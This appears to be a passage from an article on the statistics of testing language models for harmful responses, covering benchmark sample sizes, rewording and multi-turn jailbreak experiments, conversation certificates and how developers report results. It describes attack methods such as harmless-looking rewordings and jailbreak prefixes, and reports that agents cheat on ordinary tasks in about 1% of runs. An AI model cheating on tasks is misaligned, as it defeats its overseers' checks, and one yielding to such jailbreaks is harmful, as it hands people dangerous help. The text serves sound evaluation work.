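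Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's rate of harmful responses. If a new model halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement with AdvBench and a 19% chance with HarmBench. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur's simulation treats the two models' results as independent. In practice, both models would get the same prompts, and comparing their results prompt by prompt could require fewer prompts.

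The figures in the table are also optimistic because benchmark prompts often come in families, such as ten versions of one template. A standard correction for correlated results divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the family size and ρ the correlation between results within a family. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

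### Failed attacks as evidence

Developers also hire people to attack a model and cite failed attacks as evidence that it is safe. The likelihood ratio applies here too, with the attackers' chance of success in place of the harm rate. In an example from Kaur, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A passive benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts for the same shift when u is 0.1%. The comparison is loose because the red-team example defines an unsafe model as one that the team can usually break, while the benchmark defines it as one with a harm rate of 0.1%.

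A team's failure to break a model can be weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the team has a high success rate. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it fails on 10% of the unsafe models and 15% of the safe ones, so a failure raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 1.5. Published attack success rates usually leave out the rate for safe models.

One way to measure the first number is to run the attack against a model known to give the harmful responses. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the attackers' success rate against them.

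If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each to the previous answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial. A second independent trial needs a fresh start, with another expert or another random seed. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence for safety.

### What the prompts leave out

A test that finds no harmful responses bounds the average probability of harm over the population its prompts came from. Without a further assumption, it gives no bound for the prompts users send, because a kind of request missing from the test could make up most of the traffic and produce a harmful response every time.

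A test result can bound the harm rate in use if the tester assumes a limit on how far the prompts in use differ from the test population. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test population. Each prompt then contributes at most ten times as much to the average, so the average harm probability in use is at most ten times as high. If 5,000 independent test prompts produce no harmful responses, the upper bound is 0.06% for the test population and 0.6% for use. The tester would have to defend the factor of ten with data on what users ask.

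Existing benchmarks are a poor match for ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the measure, and about 0.06 to users' questions. Attackers' prompts may look more like the benchmarks', but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

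A developer can avoid part of this problem by testing on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour using a simulated deployment based on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Staff at an AI company probably use a coding agent differently from the public, so a forecast for customers would still need an assumption like the one above.

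### More samples do not add wordings

Even a benchmark that covers the right topics includes only a few wordings of each request. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier, rewording each of 309 requests in 25 harmless-looking ways shifted p by orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimates for two of these requests, one about spreading xenophobic attitudes and one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

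| Request | Model | p, original wording | p, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

Suppose a tester draws 100,000 responses from Phi-4 to the original request about xenophobia. If the estimate is right, there is a 91% chance that none is harmful, in which case the tester could say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.003%. That bound would be correct for the original wording, but a user who asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread" would get a harmful response about one time in five. Ten samples of this second wording would probably have revealed the problem.

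The smallest values in the table are too small to check, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but neither problem could explain a difference between one in a million and one in five. The experiment also leaves out four StrongREJECT requests about biosecurity, because Grok-3, which wrote the rewordings, refused to rephrase them.

It is better to spread the same number of samples over many wordings. If a thousand responses spread over 25 wordings are all clean, the upper bound on the average p is 0.3%, the same bound that a thousand clean responses to one wording would give for that wording alone. This is also true of separate prompts. The estimate for each wording is less precise, but that seldom matters if users can choose their own wording.

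### Certifying whole conversations

Users can also spread a request over several messages. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines a probability distribution over conversations, samples from it, and computes a confidence interval for the share of conversations that contain a harmful response. The paper calls the result a certificate.

They start from 68 harmful goals in HarmBench, 28 of them about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models write related but less harmful questions, and the researchers keep about 100. They link two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation consists of five of these questions, chosen in one of four ways:

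- **Random:** any five questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front.
- **Linked:** each question has a link to the next.
- **Linked to target:** the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** after an answer, the next question tends to move closer to the goal, and after a refusal, further away.

For each goal and each method, they sample 50 conversations. GPT-4o judges whether any response in a conversation gives away the harmful information, and the Clopper-Pearson formula turns the number of conversations where one does into a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the cybercrime goals.

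| Model | Random | Linked | Linked to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 12% to 37% | 20% to 47% | 20% to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 23% to 51% | 31% to 60% | 32% to 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% to 66% | 26% to 55% | 43% to 72% | 39% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 47% to 75% | 54% to 81% | 54% to 81% |

The intervals are valid for the conversations that the researchers defined, but a different definition could have led to different certified numbers. Random questions with jailbreaks are the weakest attack on Claude Sonnet 4 and the strongest on DeepSeek-R1. Under this attack, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, appears much safer than Llama 3.3 70B, but with linked questions the two are almost equal. Wang and colleagues chose the four methods to resemble natural attack strategies, and their framework accepts any other distribution.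 They present no data on how often real attackers use each strategy.

This objection matters more for the upper limits than for the lower ones. If at least 72% of random conversations with DeepSeek-R1 produce a harmful response, an attacker needs little skill to get one, however real attackers behave. But an upper limit of 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't limit the success rate of someone who finds a conversation that works and repeats it. With 50 conversations, the upper limit can't fall below 7.1% even if all of them are harmless.

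### What developers and testers publish

Readers can judge a result only if they know the counts behind it. Kaur reviewed nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in these reports included both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials, and no report described how results within a prompt were correlated. The review doesn't cover the 2026 system cards.

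Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gives an exact count of flagged prompts but not of harmful responses, so the rate of harmful responses can only be bounded. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. It sampled five responses per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

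The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests for help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's front page lists these percentages without counts or confidence intervals. If each percentage came from 1,000 independent attempts, the intervals for the two OpenAI models would be 0.8% to 2.3% and 1.5% to 3.4%, so their order could be due to chance. With 10,000 attempts each, the intervals would no longer overlap.

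The tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeated runs don't add new scenarios. If all of Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, at a rate of 20%, the standard error clustered by scenario would be 0.8 percentage points, as large as the score itself. The 0.3-point difference between the two models would then be too small to support a claim that they differ on other tasks.

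Gray Swan publishes counts for its latest public contest, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8%. These attempts aren't independent, because people adapt their attacks and reuse the ones that work, and only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke any model. A margin of error that assumed independence would be about 0.01 percentage points, but it wouldn't measure how much the success rate would change with a different group of attackers.

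A safety claim based on a benchmark result also needs to specify the exact model version and the safeguards in place. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio describes a test that asked the model to help evade the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, as did variants with the production safeguards. A claim about "GPT-6.2 Astra" without these details could therefore refer to a model that refused almost none of the requests or to one that refused them all.

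Kaur proposes a reporting form that would prevent most of these ambiguities. It has fields for the numbers of failures and trials, counted in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within prompts, an exact interval, and the attackers' success rate against a model known to be unsafe. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test.

### From counts to a claim

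Suppose a developer wants to know how often a persistent user could get help with fraud. In October, users sent 6,000 different English requests for such help. The developer draws 400 of them at random and samples 50 responses to each, 20,000 in all. A classifier flags 34 responses, and two reviewers agree that 30 of them are harmful. These 30 come from six requests, which produced 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 21 harmful responses.

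The pooled rate is 30 in 20,000, or 0.15%, with a clustered interval of −0.06% to 0.36%, which includes impossible values. For a persistent user, the any-of-50 rate is the more relevant summary, and it has a simple interval. Each request either produced a harmful response in 50 tries or didn't, and the 400 requests are independent draws, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies to 6 in 400. The estimate is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.55% to 3.2%. The developer can then write:

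> We tested model version 4.1 of 30 October 2026 with its standard system prompt and filters, at temperature 1.0 and with up to 1,000 tokens per response. We drew 400 requests at random from 6,000 English requests for help with fraud that users sent in October. We sampled 50 responses to each request, a number we fixed in advance, and started a new conversation for each response. Classifier version 3 flagged 34 responses, and two reviewers confirmed 30 of them as harmful. Six requests (1.5%) produced at least one confirmed harmful response in 50 tries. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for this rate among requests of this kind is 0.55% to 3.2%. The worst request produced a confirmed harmful response in 21 of 50 tries. We did not test jailbreaks, other languages or longer conversations.

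The claim is worded as "confirmed" because the classifier may have missed some harm. Suppose the reviewers also read 2,000 of the unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. At 95% confidence, up to 28 of the unflagged responses could be harmful. If each of those came from a different request with no confirmed harmful response, 8.5% of the requests would have failed instead of 1.5%. To lower the upper limit from 28 to three, the reviewers would have to read more than half of the 20,000 responses.
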